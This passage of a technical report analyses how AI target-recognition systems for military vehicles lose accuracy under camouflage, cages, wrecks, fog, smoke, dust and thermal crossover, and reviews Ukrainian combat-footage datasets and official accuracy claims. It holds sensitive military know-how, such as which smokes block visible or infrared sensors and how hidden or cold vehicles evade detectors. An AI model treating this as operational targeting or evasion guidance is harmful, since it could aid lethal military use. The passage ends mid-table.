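Training on every variant reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that published methods averaged 99.1% accuracy on ten classes when MSTAR's T-72 and BMP-2 were each represented by one vehicle, but 96.5% when all three T-72s and all three BMP-2s appeared in both training and testing.

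The HDANet experiments suggest that recognition can depend heavily on a single part of a vehicle. When the researchers erased everything outside the bright area of the vehicle, including its shadow, two older networks became about five and six points less accurate on differently equipped T-72s. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the gun barrel, which is visible in the T-72's shadow. A turtle shell would replace much of that shadow with a box-shaped one.

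In the same experiments, the researchers crudely imitated missing parts by setting squares of pixels to zero at random positions around the centre of each chip. With squares 15 pixels (4.5 metres) wide, the six networks scored between 69% and 87% on the ten classes, compared with 96% to nearly 100% on intact images. As with the blacked-out chips described earlier, some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

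All these tests used changes that an army makes in peacetime. Adding a fuel drum or a side skirt alters only part of a vehicle's outline. The 1990s tests included no T-72 enclosed in shed-like armor, as some tanks in Ukraine have been, so a score of 98% on MSTAR's variants is weak evidence of how well recognition would work there.

### Vehicles under nets and branches

The TNO experiment is closer to what a drone camera might capture at the front. Stein and colleagues collected photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all uncovered, with 24 training images of each. They used these images to adapt GroundingDINO, a detector that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary pictures, and repeated every training run three times.

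They then searched the web for real photographs of the same types under camouflage and found enough for seven: the CV90 infantry vehicle, the M1A2 Abrams, Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, and the Fennek, a light wheeled scout car. The test set has 303 photographs, of which 93 show foliage, 141 netting and 69 multi-spectral camouflage, which armies use against infrared and radar sensors as well as the eye. The score of 86.6 comes from 190 uncovered photographs of the same seven types.

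Foliage lowered the detector's accuracy most, with an mAP of 54.1, followed by netting with 60.4. Stein and colleagues explain that both break up the vehicle's outline and hide its edges. Multi-spectral covers mainly change the surface and leave the shape visible, and the detector scored 75.4 on them. That score isn't strictly comparable with the others because it covers only four of the seven types, and a different mix of types would have changed the score even without camouflage.

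Most of the photographs were taken from the ground at close range, and the vehicles are generally easy to see. Stein and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in naming the vehicle, since six of the seven types have tracks, a turret and a gun barrel. This is plausible, but mAP combines finding, box placement and naming in a single number, and they don't report the parts separately. Some of the drop in mAP could come from misplaced boxes, because it is hard to tell where a vehicle ends when branches stick out on every side. In images taken from a kilometre up, finding the vehicle may well be harder than naming it.

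There is also no human score for comparison. An experienced soldier would probably identify a Leopard 2 covered in netting at close range from its running gear or the shape of its gun, which would make the loss a case of brittleness. Showing the photographs to a panel of soldiers would test this assumption, and 303 is few enough to make that practical.

### What the edited images and the black bars achieved

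Stein and colleagues next tried to prepare the detector for camouflage without showing it any real examples. They gave the training photographs to two AI image editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, with written instructions to add foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers and leave the vehicle unchanged. This produced 1,080 images. For comparison, they made another set by covering 20% to 40% of each original photograph with parallel black bars at random angles.

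The table gives the mAP for training sets in which a quarter of the images were altered and the rest were originals.

| Added to the original photographs | Uncovered | All covered | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
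| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen edits and black bars | 85.6 | 69.9 | – | – | – |

The Qwen edits recovered 13 of the 30 points the detector lost to camouflage, without lowering its score on uncovered vehicles. The detector was still about 17 points below its original score.

Camouflage hides parts of a vehicle and changes how the visible parts look, whereas black bars only hide parts. A detector trained on images with black bars can't rely on always seeing the barrel, so it has to learn other cues as well, but it learns nothing about leaves or nets. The bars raised the score by 5.8 points, or 44% of the gain from the Qwen edits. Training on partly hidden vehicles therefore seems to account for a good part of that gain, and any developer can do it without an image generator.

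For vehicles under camouflage netting, training with bars gained 8.1 points, compared with 14.4 for the Qwen edits. For foliage, bars gained only 4.5 points, compared with 20.1, so the detector evidently learned something from realistic leaves that it could not learn from bars. Adding bars to the Qwen edits brought no further improvement, presumably because the edited images already hide parts of the vehicles.

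This comparison is imperfect because the bars run across the whole picture while the edits concentrate on the vehicle, so the two hide different parts and different amounts. The advantage of the edits also depends on the share of training images altered. With half altered instead of a quarter, the bars scored 62.8 and the Qwen edits 61.5, although the edits stayed ahead on foliage. Stein and colleagues singled out the one-quarter mix because it gave the best scores on the covered test photographs. A developer preparing for a future war would not have such photographs to guide the choice, so 69.9 is probably somewhat optimistic.

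Neither the edits nor the bars helped with multi-spectral covers. Stein and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included few pictures of them, since the ones it generated looked unconvincing. They trained Qwen further on 14 real photographs of vehicles under such covers, each paired with a copy from which Qwen had removed the cover. When the retrained Qwen edited half of the detector's training images, the detector scored 79.8 on multi-spectral covers, 4.4 points above the original detector, but its score on all covered vehicles fell to 64.9.

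An editor probably couldn't have drawn a convincing turtle tank in 2023 either, because none existed. The result with 14 photographs suggests that a few pictures might be enough to start producing training images once a new modification appears. But until somebody takes those pictures, the detector will have to recognize the new vehicle without having been trained on it.

### Wrecks as false targets

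The software may fail to recognise a damaged vehicle that can still fight, or it may report a knocked-out vehicle as a target. There is little public evidence on either error beyond the accounts of Project Maven, which mention trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets but give no figures.

The second error grows more common as a war goes on, because wrecks stay where they are. Suppose a sector holds 20 working tanks and 60 wrecks, and the detector reports 90% of the working tanks and half of the wrecks. It will report 18 working tanks and 30 wrecks, so only 38% of its reports will be of working tanks. Early in the war, when the sector had no wrecks, the figure would have been 100% for the same detector and tanks.

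Training that helps with camouflage could make this worse. A detector trained on vehicles with hidden turrets learns to recognise a tank when its turret isn't visible, so it may be more likely to report a burnt hull whose turret lies ten metres away. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to run the TNO detectors, trained with and without the altered images, on photographs of wrecks and count the false reports.

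Making "wreck" a separate class should work for a hull with no turret, which looks different from any working tank. It will not work for a tank that lost a track to a mine, since the damage may be on the far side or hidden by grass. A thermal camera won't always tell wrecks from working tanks either, because a tank that burned an hour ago is still warm, and a working tank that has waited in ambush all night may be cold. A record of where earlier strikes hit may help more than a better picture, because a tank that hasn't moved for a week is probably out of action.

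Hitting a disabled vehicle is sometimes the right decision. Both armies in Ukraine send drones to destroy abandoned tanks so that the enemy can't tow them away and repair them. Whether to strike a disabled vehicle depends on its condition and the commander's plans, and the image might show its condition but not the plans.

### Is "tracked vehicle" a good enough answer?

If exact names fail first, the software could give broader ones. This doesn't require a new network, because a program can add the scores of related classes. Suppose a caged tank gets 0.35 for T-72, 0.30 for T-80, 0.20 for T-64 and 0.15 for truck. The three tank scores add up to 0.85, so the software could report "tank" even though no exact name scores above 0.35.

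Another experiment by Jones and Bhanu shows how much this can help. They simulated radar images of three tanks with turned turrets and of a Scud missile launcher with its missile raised, then ran an earlier version of their program on all 2,520 of them. It named 93.1% correctly. The Abrams was the hardest, at 84%, because its turret is large and more of its bright points moved. But at least 170 of the 173 errors gave one tank the name of another, so with the labels "tank" and "launcher" the program would have been right more than 99.8% of the time. (These were clean simulated images with only four possible answers, so real gains would be smaller.)

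A broad label is often enough to alert a person. An analyst who hears that three tracked vehicles are moving towards a village can look at the video and work out what they are. Some fielded systems already use broad classes, such as "tanks" and "artillery" in the Ukrainian ZIR kit.

A weapon that acts on its output without a human check needs more than a broad label. Six of the seven vehicles in the TNO test would merge into "tracked vehicle with a gun", which would remove most of the possible naming errors. But one of the six is the Russian T-90, and the other five are Western types that Ukraine's army has received in some version. The broad label would discard the distinction that might stop a Ukrainian drone from attacking a Ukrainian Leopard. The label "tracked vehicle" alone would also cover ambulances, recovery vehicles and farm tractors.

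Identifying the exact model is an unreliable safeguard too. It doesn't reveal the side when both armies drive the T-72, and it is the first ability the software loses when crews add cages and nets. It is safer to have the software report the broad category and to determine the side by other means, such as known positions, radio identification or a human decision. But a broad label doesn't help with the turtle tank, which may not look like a tracked vehicle at all, or with the motorcycle, which the software can identify correctly without establishing whether the rider is a soldier.

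## How do weather, dust, smoke and heat degrade recognition?

Bad weather harms recognition in two ways. Fog or smoke can erase the difference between a tank and the hedge behind it, and training cannot recover detail that never reached the camera. A cold engine or snow on the hull may leave plenty of detail but make the tank look unlike those in the training set, and more varied training images can help with that. Most public measurements don't separate these two effects. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports one of the clearest thermal results, in which a detector missed 38% of small drones that differed in temperature from their surroundings and 65% of those that did not.

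### What fog, snow and hot air do to a visible image

Particles in the air scatter some of the light from a vehicle away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Dark objects turn paler with distance until they match the horizon. Contrast is the difference in brightness between a target and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. For a dark object seen against the horizon sky, it falls exponentially:

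C(R) = C(0) exp(−3.912 R/V)

C(0) is the contrast close up, R is the distance and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. The constant comes from this definition, since ln 0.02 = −3.912. With a visibility of 2 kilometres, 56% of the contrast remains at 300 metres, 14% at 1 kilometre and 2% at 2 kilometres.

But a tank usually stands against the ground, so the loss also depends on how bright the ground is. If T is the exponential factor above and S is the brightness of the horizon sky divided by that of the ground, the share of contrast that survives is T / (T + S(1 − T)), which equals T only if S is 1. Darker ground increases the loss because the scattered daylight is brighter relative to it. The table shows the result for a nearly horizontal view over 1 kilometre with 2 kilometres of visibility. It uses typical values of S from the US Department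 of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986), a handbook for sensor designers.

| Background | Contrast left, no cloud above the haze | Contrast left, overcast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh snow | 45% | 14% |
| Desert | 11% | 2.3% |
| Forest | 3.2% | 0.7% |

A detector that works in desert haze could fail in equally thick haze at the edge of a forest, even if it was trained on both backgrounds in clear air.

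The effect of falling snow on visibility is harder to predict than that of haze because the type of snow matters as much as the amount. Shirkey and Tofsted (2006), in *High Resolution Electro-Optical Aerosol Phase Function Database PFNDAT2006*, calculate that snowfall equivalent to one millimetre of water an hour allows about 0.8 kilometres of visibility if the flakes are dry and 6.7 kilometres if they are wet. Over 1 kilometre, less than 1% of the contrast against the horizon would remain in the dry snow, compared with 56% in the wet. A recognition score "in snow" is therefore hard to interpret without the visibility. It also matters whether the snow was falling or lying on the ground, a detail missing from the public accounts of Maven's reported drop in performance in snow.

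Hot ground heats the air unevenly, and each pocket of air bends light by a slightly different amount, so edges shimmer and fine detail smears. The Department of Defense handbook describes this turbulence as strongest in the middle of the day and weakest shortly before dawn and after sunset. It affects visible cameras more than thermal ones. The blur would hide a gun barrel or the gaps between wheels long before it hid the whole vehicle, so it should interfere more with naming a vehicle than with finding it.

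### Why some smoke blocks light but not heat

A particle's size relative to the wavelength determines how strongly it scatters radiation. When particles are much smaller than the wavelength, scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, so the finest haze scatters long-wave infrared at 10 micrometres about 100,000 times less than green light. Particles scatter most efficiently when they are similar in size to the wavelength. Particles much larger than both wavelengths, such as raindrops and snowflakes, scatter visible light and infrared about equally.

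Thermal cameras see through haze well, but their advantage over visible-light cameras is much smaller in rain or snow. Fog falls between these cases. Its effect on a thermal camera depends on droplet size, and the handbook warns that visibility alone can't predict it. Water vapour also absorbs radiation in both thermal bands but very little visible light, so a thermal camera can lose range on a humid day even when the air looks clear.

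For smoke, engineers use a law of the same form:

T = exp(−α C L)

Here T is the share of radiation that gets through, C is the smoke's concentration in grams per cubic metre and L is the cloud's thickness in metres. The mass extinction coefficient α, in square metres per gram, measures how much radiation each gram blocks at a given wavelength. The table gives measured coefficients that Shirkey and Tofsted compiled for three military smokes. The last two columns apply the law to a cloud with C × L = 10 grams per square metre, such as 0.1 grams per cubic metre over 100 metres.

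| Smoke | α, visible | α, mid-wave (3–5 µm) | α, long-wave (8–12 µm) | Mid-wave let through | Long-wave let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog oil | 7.73 | 0.270 | 0.014 | 7% | 87% |
| Hexachloroethane | 4.58 | 0.190 | 0.052 | 15% | 59% |
| White phosphorus | 3.94 | 0.290 | 0.366 | 5% | 3% |

A cloud with only a tenth as much smoke would let through 2% or less of visible light for all three types, but at least 69% of the infrared in either band. Fog oil condenses into droplets with a median diameter of about 0.6 micrometres, close to the wavelength of visible light and far below 10 micrometres. An army can hide tanks from daylight cameras behind it while a long-wave camera sees them almost normally. A mid-wave camera would do well in the thin cloud and badly in the thick one. (The figures for the thick cloud are rough, since each coefficient is an average over a band, and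 some wavelengths in the band get through more easily than others.)

Some smokes block infrared as well as visible light. White phosphorus produces droplets that probably absorb long-wave radiation as well as scattering it, which would explain why its extinction coefficient is no lower in the long-wave band than in the mid-wave band. Troops can also add graphite to fog oil to screen the infrared, according to the National Research Council's *Fog-Oil Smoke* (1997). White phosphorus also burns, so a thermal camera records hot patches in the cloud. The handbook lists such patches as clutter that makes an observer search longer, miss targets or accept more false alarms. A detector could make the same errors, and only the false alarms on hot patches seem fixable by training.

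Explosions and vehicles throw up coarse grains of dust that block both visible and infrared light, but Shirkey and Tofsted note that they settle in about 20 seconds. The fine dust that stays in the air blocks mainly visible light. If a tank disappears in its own dust cloud, a thermal detector should therefore find it again sooner than a visible-light one.

### Where a vehicle's heat comes from

A running tank has a hot engine and exhaust, and friction warms its tracks and wheels. The sun heats the plates that face it, and thin plates warm and cool faster than thick ones. Rain brings the hull and the ground closer in temperature, and evaporation then cools whatever stays wet. If snow covers a cold hull, a thermal camera records the temperature of the snow, so the vehicle may differ from the field around it only in shape.

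Mid-wave and long-wave thermal cameras show these parts differently. By Planck's law, a surface at 127°C emits about 20 times as much radiation as one at 27°C at a wavelength of 4 micrometres, but only 3.4 times as much at 10 micrometres, so an exhaust stands out more in a mid-wave image than in a long-wave one. Lenhard and colleagues point out that mid-wave cameras, unlike long-wave ones, also pick up a good deal of reflected sunlight by day. A network trained on daytime mid-wave images may therefore have learned sun glints that vanish at night, as well as heat patterns that change with the hour.

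A thermal camera loses contrast when a target and its background are equally warm. This is called thermal crossover, and it typically happens around dawn and again around dusk, because the steel of a parked vehicle is usually warmer than the grass beside it by mid-afternoon and cooler by the end of the night. Different parts of the vehicle reach crossover at different times, so a tank seldom disappears completely, but its outline may break up. Air turbulence is also weakest at these hours, so a visible-light camera may get its clearest view just as the thermal camera loses contrast.

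Lenhard and colleagues measured the effect of crossover by testing a long-wave detector on drone videos whose makers had labelled crossover frame by frame. The share of drones missed rose from 38% to 65% with crossover. This rise is probably due largely to lost information rather than unfamiliarity, because crossover affects more than half of the labelled drones in the collection and the detector had presumably trained on many of them. The comparison is limited because crossover may coincide with other difficulties, such as buildings in the background, and because the targets were mostly tiny, unlike a tank at 1 kilometre.

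Small tests on larger targets point the same way. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) flew a drone 45 metres above a motorway in Virginia. Detectors that used only thermal images did poorly at noon, when the asphalt was warm. Just after sunset, the thermal-only detector that did best on oncoming traffic found about a third of all the cars. Detectors that used only colour images did worst at that hour, so the thermal camera still helped. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), a thermal drone survey detected 77%, 81% and 100% of the people present on its morning flights, its best time of day. The ground warmed during the day and stayed warm for several hours after the sun was highest. The survey made too few flights for firm statistics, but it illustrates that crossover can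 also happen outside dawn and dusk. It occurs whenever the background is as warm as the target, which for a person on sunlit rock could be at noon.

### The cold, parked tank

A thermal training set can miss an ordinary case, as the US Army's infrared videos do. Safdar and colleagues describe the setting as desert, and all the engines were on because the vehicles kept driving. The videos include cool plates at night and hot plates by day, but none shows a tank that has been parked under trees since the previous evening.

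A network can come to depend on engine heat, a cue that a crew can remove by switching off the engine. The heat isn't strictly a shortcut, because it belongs to the vehicle, unlike the grass in MSTAR. But a bright patch at the back of the hull is easy to learn and, like the grass, can keep the network from learning the dimmer outline of the turret. A cold T-72 would also lose the heat signature that may have helped Safdar and colleagues' detector find it at 3 kilometres. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test of filming the same vehicles from the same spots a day after their crews switched them off.

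Inverting training images at random is an easy but partial remedy. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) did this in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, so that hot objects appeared dark as often as bright. This prepares a detector for a uniformly cold tank on warm ground, which looks roughly like the negative of a warm tank on cold ground. The remedy is partial because the negative of a running tank still has a distinct patch where the engine is, which a cold tank lacks.

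Filters that give daylight photographs a thermal look are less helpful. Shuvo, Panth and Chowdhury (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, made greyscale, thermal-style, night-vision and "ObscuraVision" versions of a set of military drone images and used them to train and test a detector. A filter can change colours and contrast, but it can't add heat differences that the original photograph didn't record, such as the warmer engine of a truck that has just arrived next to an identical parked one. A good score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on real thermal images.

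### When the camera changes the picture

A thermal sensor measures thousands of levels of radiation, which the camera usually reduces to 256 shades of grey. Most cameras adjust this conversion from frame to frame according to what is in view. Lenhard and colleagues show a case in which the contrast of the whole image shifted abruptly and the detector lost a drone that was still visible.

Combat produces the hot objects that cause such shifts. Suppose a camera spreads temperatures from 0 to 40°C evenly over its 256 shades. A vehicle 3°C warmer than the ground stands out by 19 shades. If a burning truck enters the frame and the camera stretches its scale to 400°C, the same vehicle stands out by only two. This is an extreme case, because real cameras do not scale evenly with temperature and many cut off the hottest values. The sensor still measured the difference, but the stored image has lost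 most of it. Engineers could avoid the problem by giving the network the sensor's original measurements.

A change of camera can degrade recognition as much as the weather can. Lenhard and colleagues compared two cameras that had filmed the same drone flights at the same places. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored an mAP of 45.9 on the second's, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the second's own images. There was almost no loss in the other direction. The detector trained on the second camera's images scored 61.4 on the first's, compared with 62.5 for the one trained on the first's own images. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and field of view, so differences in image processing don't explain all of the loss.

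### What training can restore

The distinction between lost information and unfamiliar appearance can be expressed mathematically. Suppose that close-up images of a tank and a truck differ by 5 shades of grey in each of 100 pixels, and that random camera noise has a standard deviation of 5 shades. The separation between the two vehicles, relative to the noise, is d = 5 × √100 / 5 = 10. A classifier with perfect templates of both would err with probability Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two vehicles are equally common, no other classifier could do better. At d = 10, it would make fewer than one error in a million images.

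Fog that leaves 14% of the difference reduces the separation to 1.4 and raises the lowest possible error rate to 24%. With 2% left, the lowest possible rate is 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training can reduce a network's errors in fog, but not below these limits. Better data can lower the limits. Averaging 25 video frames cuts the noise fivefold, if the noise is independent between frames and nothing moves, which would lower the 24% to about 0.02% and the 46% to 31%.

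Engineers can rarely calculate the limit for real vehicles, but they can estimate it by training on the difficult images and seeing how far accuracy recovers. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* gives an example with a change of band instead of weather. A classifier recognised ten types of vehicle in mid-wave images 99.2% of the time. Adapted to visible images of the same vehicles without any visible labels, it reached 71.6%. With labels for 1% of the visible images it reached 80.2%, and with 10% it reached 94.9%. Most of the missing accuracy was therefore due to unfamiliar appearance, since the visible images plainly contained enough information. (The researchers divided video frames at random between training and testing, so near-copies probably inflate all these scores.)

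The same procedure would work for fog. A developer who knows the distance to each object can simulate fog by multiplying each pixel by T and adding 1 − T times the brightness of the sky. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment because it changes only one factor, although its conclusions depend on how accurate the simulation is. Few public scores exist for military vehicle detectors in real fog, dust or smoke, or for the same vehicles in different seasons.

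The study by Eker and colleagues at TNO provides the best evidence on what training can restore for infrared images from an unfamiliar drone survey. They trained a detector to find vehicles, without naming the type, in three collections of long-wave infrared drone images. It scored an mAP of 63.3 on new images from those collections, averaged over strict and lenient rules for box placement. They then tested it on two collections not used in training: Kust4K, which has a similar viewpoint to the training images, and VTUAV, which was taken from a drone 5 to 20 metres above the ground. Most of the training images were taken from 80 metres or more.

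Next, they tested how much of the loss they could recover with colour photographs of the new scenes, which are much easier to get than infrared ones. They added the photographs to the training set unchanged, converted to greyscale, or turned into imitation infrared by an image generator.

| Added to the training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs | 57.1 | 30.1 |
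| Greyscale photographs | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Imitation infrared | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Imitation infrared in three styles | 59.3 | 40.6 |
| Greyscale and imitation infrared | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real infrared from the new scenes | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Greyscale photographs contain no information about heat, but on Kust4K they produced half the gain that real infrared did. The part of the loss they recovered must have come from unfamiliar scenes, sizes and viewpoints. On VTUAV, greyscale produced only 30% of the gain from real infrared, and imitation infrared added more. The three styles, which copied the look of the three original collections, also helped there, probably because one happened to resemble VTUAV's real infrared images.

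Eker and colleagues stress that engine heat and the weather of the past few hours leave no reliable trace in a colour photograph, so many thermal images are compatible with each one. When they ran the generator repeatedly on one scene, some results showed warm roads with cool vehicles and others gave the vehicles more contrast. An older method that produces a single version of each photograph did worse than plain greyscale. Another generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the boxes marking them no longer fitted, and training on its images lowered both scores by 4.5 points.

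The best mixtures still fell 5 points short of real infrared on Kust4K and about 11 short on VTUAV. Part of that gap reflects missing information about heat, and part probably reflects the advantage of training on images from the same camera and places as the test images, which an army entering new territory wouldn't have.

Choosing a different network is unlikely to close gaps of this size. On Lenhard and colleagues' main test set, seven detectors trained on the same images scored between 64.8 and 75.9 by a lenient measure of mAP. One detector trained separately on five different sets of images scored between 13.1 and 74.7. The highest score came from training on images from the same collection as the test set, so the range partly reflects how much the collections differ.

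### What radar avoids, and what it doesn't

Fog, smoke and dust hardly affect MSTAR's radar images because the radar's three-centimetre wavelength is at least a thousand times the size of a typical fog droplet. Thermal crossover doesn't affect the images either, because radar doesn't record temperature. Radars with shorter wavelengths are more vulnerable to weather. Some missile seekers use 94 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about three millimetres, close to the size of raindrops and snowflakes. At that frequency, according to the Department of Defense handbook, even drizzle can return enough echo to hide a target.

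Sheeny (2020), in *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, recorded road scenes in sun, cloud, fog, rain, snow and darkness, and found radar more robust than cameras and laser scanners for detecting vehicles in bad weather. But detecting a car on a road is much easier than telling a T-72 from a T-62.

Radar can penetrate rain, but wet grass still returns a different echo from dry grass, and wet snow on a hull can alter the echoes from the plates beneath. A network that relies on the grass, as several did on MSTAR, could lose that cue after one wet night, even if the radar image is clear. The large drops in accuracy on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes show that a change of ground can seriously degrade recognition, but those scenes differed in far more than moisture. Imaging the same parked vehicles before and after rain would measure the effect directly.

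## Why are combat images scarce, and does wartime footage solve it?

More varied training images would reduce many of the losses in accuracy described so far, but few armies have them. Ukraine is the main exception. Its forces have filmed millions of hours of combat from drones since 2022, and the government now lets Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on part of that footage. It is probably the best training data any army has had for the war in which it was filmed. But no one has published an independent measurement of how accurate the resulting models are, and there is little reason to expect them to work as well in a different war.

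### Why peacetime archives are thin

An army can photograph its own tanks whenever it likes, but it may get hold of only one or two of an enemy's. MSTAR's "T-62" class shows a single tank for this sort of reason. The open web has too few pictures to make up for this. Stein and colleagues found usable photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of their 15 types. Armies have pictures from real operations but classify them because the pictures can reveal where a unit was or what its sensors can do.

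The number of possible conditions is also very large. Suppose a developer wants 20 images of every combination of 15 vehicle types, 12 headings, four viewing angles, five backgrounds, four kinds of weather and three states (clean, covered and damaged). That makes 43,200 combinations, or 864,000 images. A network can learn some of these factors separately, so it doesn't need every combination. But a peacetime archive will mostly show clean vehicles on dry ground, and may not include a burnt tank in snow.

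Someone then has to label every vehicle, and it takes an expert to tell a T-72 from a T-80 in a blurred frame. At one minute per frame, labelling five million frames would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a seven-year labelling contract, worth up to $708 million, that supports Project Maven and other programmes.

Archives also tend to come from whichever sensor was easiest to use. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, later the Defence Ministry's Avengers team, labelled video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to spot Russian columns. According to CSIS, the models lost much of their value when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the columns disappeared from most of those roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which the same vehicles appeared at new angles, sizes and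 resolutions.

### What Ukraine collects, and who may use it

OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered two million hours of drone video by December 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Ukraine collects 2 million hours of drone footage to train AI* (2024). Ritters's *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026) describes a portal that gives allied governments and companies access to wartime footage. The portal opened in March 2026 with more than two million hours and grows by over five terabytes a day.

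Probably only a small part of such an archive is carefully labelled. Avengers Labs, the ministry's training platform, holds five million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. At 30 frames a second, these would make up 46 hours of continuous video, compared with two million hours in the archive.

Volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling, with help from models. To keep the results consistent, the Avengers team wrote rules covering details such as resolution and season. It also built a test set that shares no content with the training data and includes tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is better practice than randomly splitting video frames, which inflated several of the infrared scores described earlier.

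The main collections differ in what they contain and who can train on them. The descriptions come from the organisations that run them.

| Collection | Contents | Who may train on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avengers Labs | 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones | Vetted Ukrainian companies, and up to a dozen British ones |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Visible and thermal images, mainly of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones | More than 100 Ukrainian companies |
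| Enabled Intelligence | Over 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |
| Russian Defence Ministry platform | Combat data of unspecified kinds | More than 40 organisations |

Ukraine anonymises the Avengers data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). British companies work inside a secure system and can't download the images. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports that Ukraine announced a similar arrangement with Germany in April 2026. The figure for Russia comes from *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), by the state media outlet Sputnik.

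Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced the 500,000 hours of footage as a commercial product in June 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, calls the footage labelled, validated and ready for training. At 30 frames a second it would contain 54 billion frames, too many for people to label each one by hand, so they presumably labelled a sample or used software to carry labels from frame to frame. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from or who is using it, and the announcement included no accuracy figure for any model trained on it.

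### What the official figures measure

Ukraine's best-known claims for its detection software are that Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. Both appear in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* repeated them in October 2026 and dated them to 2025.

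The 2.2-second figure measures only speed, and a program that produced many false alarms could be just as fast. A detector can process a single frame in a few thousandths of a second, so the system probably spends most of the 2.2 seconds moving video or confirming a detection over several frames.

The 70% appears to be recall, the share of real targets found, but the ministry gives no false-alarm rate. High recall is also easier to achieve on video than on single images, because the software has many chances to find each target. If it had a 5% chance of finding a tank in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would find the tank at least once in 24 frames 71% of the time. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but a score for video still can't be compared with a score for photographs.

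In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine again put the figure at 70% in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, this time of "all enemy targets", by day and night. The ministry may have reused an old number. The models may also have improved while Russian crews hid their vehicles better, or infantry, which are harder to find, may now count as targets. Another government page, from Digital State, says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but gives no score for any of these conditions.

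An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously, was less positive than the ministry. He told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that AI-assisted drones regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that good pilots could see, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. He gave no numbers and expected the problem to pass with time. His account is still useful evidence of brittleness, because if the pilots were watching the same video, the software failed to use information that was in the picture.

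The Ukrainian manufacturer was also describing drones at the front when he told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict the ministry's 70%, because software that analyses video on a server can use larger models than a cheap drone can carry. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites another developer, who said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That was in May 2025, and the technology has advanced since.

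Company figures also need careful reading. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. He demonstrated this with percentages displayed above vehicles on a screen. Those percentages are confidence scores, which don't measure how often the model was right.

### The case for combat footage

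Combat footage contains the cages, nets, mud and wrecks that peacetime collections lack, often filmed with the same cameras that the software will later use. New modifications appear in the video soon after crews start using them, so developers don't have to guess what they will look like. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* concludes that countries that want credible autonomous weapons must train them in real war conditions. Kant goes further, saying that the footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type".

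Wartime footage probably helps most with recognizing drones in the air. Russia launches Shaheds in large numbers, they look much alike, and many images show them against the sky, which varies less than the ground does. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* states that real data significantly improves recognition of such targets, but doesn't say by how much. It also mentions technology that automates 95% of the interception process, but that figure is not a success rate.

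### What the footage leaves out

Ground vehicles try to hide, and people can only label the ones they find. Let p(x) be how often vehicles with appearance x occur at the front, and s(x) the chance that someone finds and labels such a vehicle. The labelled archive then follows

p(x | labelled) ∝ s(x) p(x),

so it contains too many easy vehicles and too few hard ones. This is selection bias. Statisticians normally correct it by giving each example a weight of 1/s(x), but that fails where s(x) is zero, because an archive with no examples of a well-hidden tank has nothing to weight.

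The bias distorts test scores as well as training. Here is an invented example with 200 vehicles:

| | In the open | Under nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles present | 100 | 100 |
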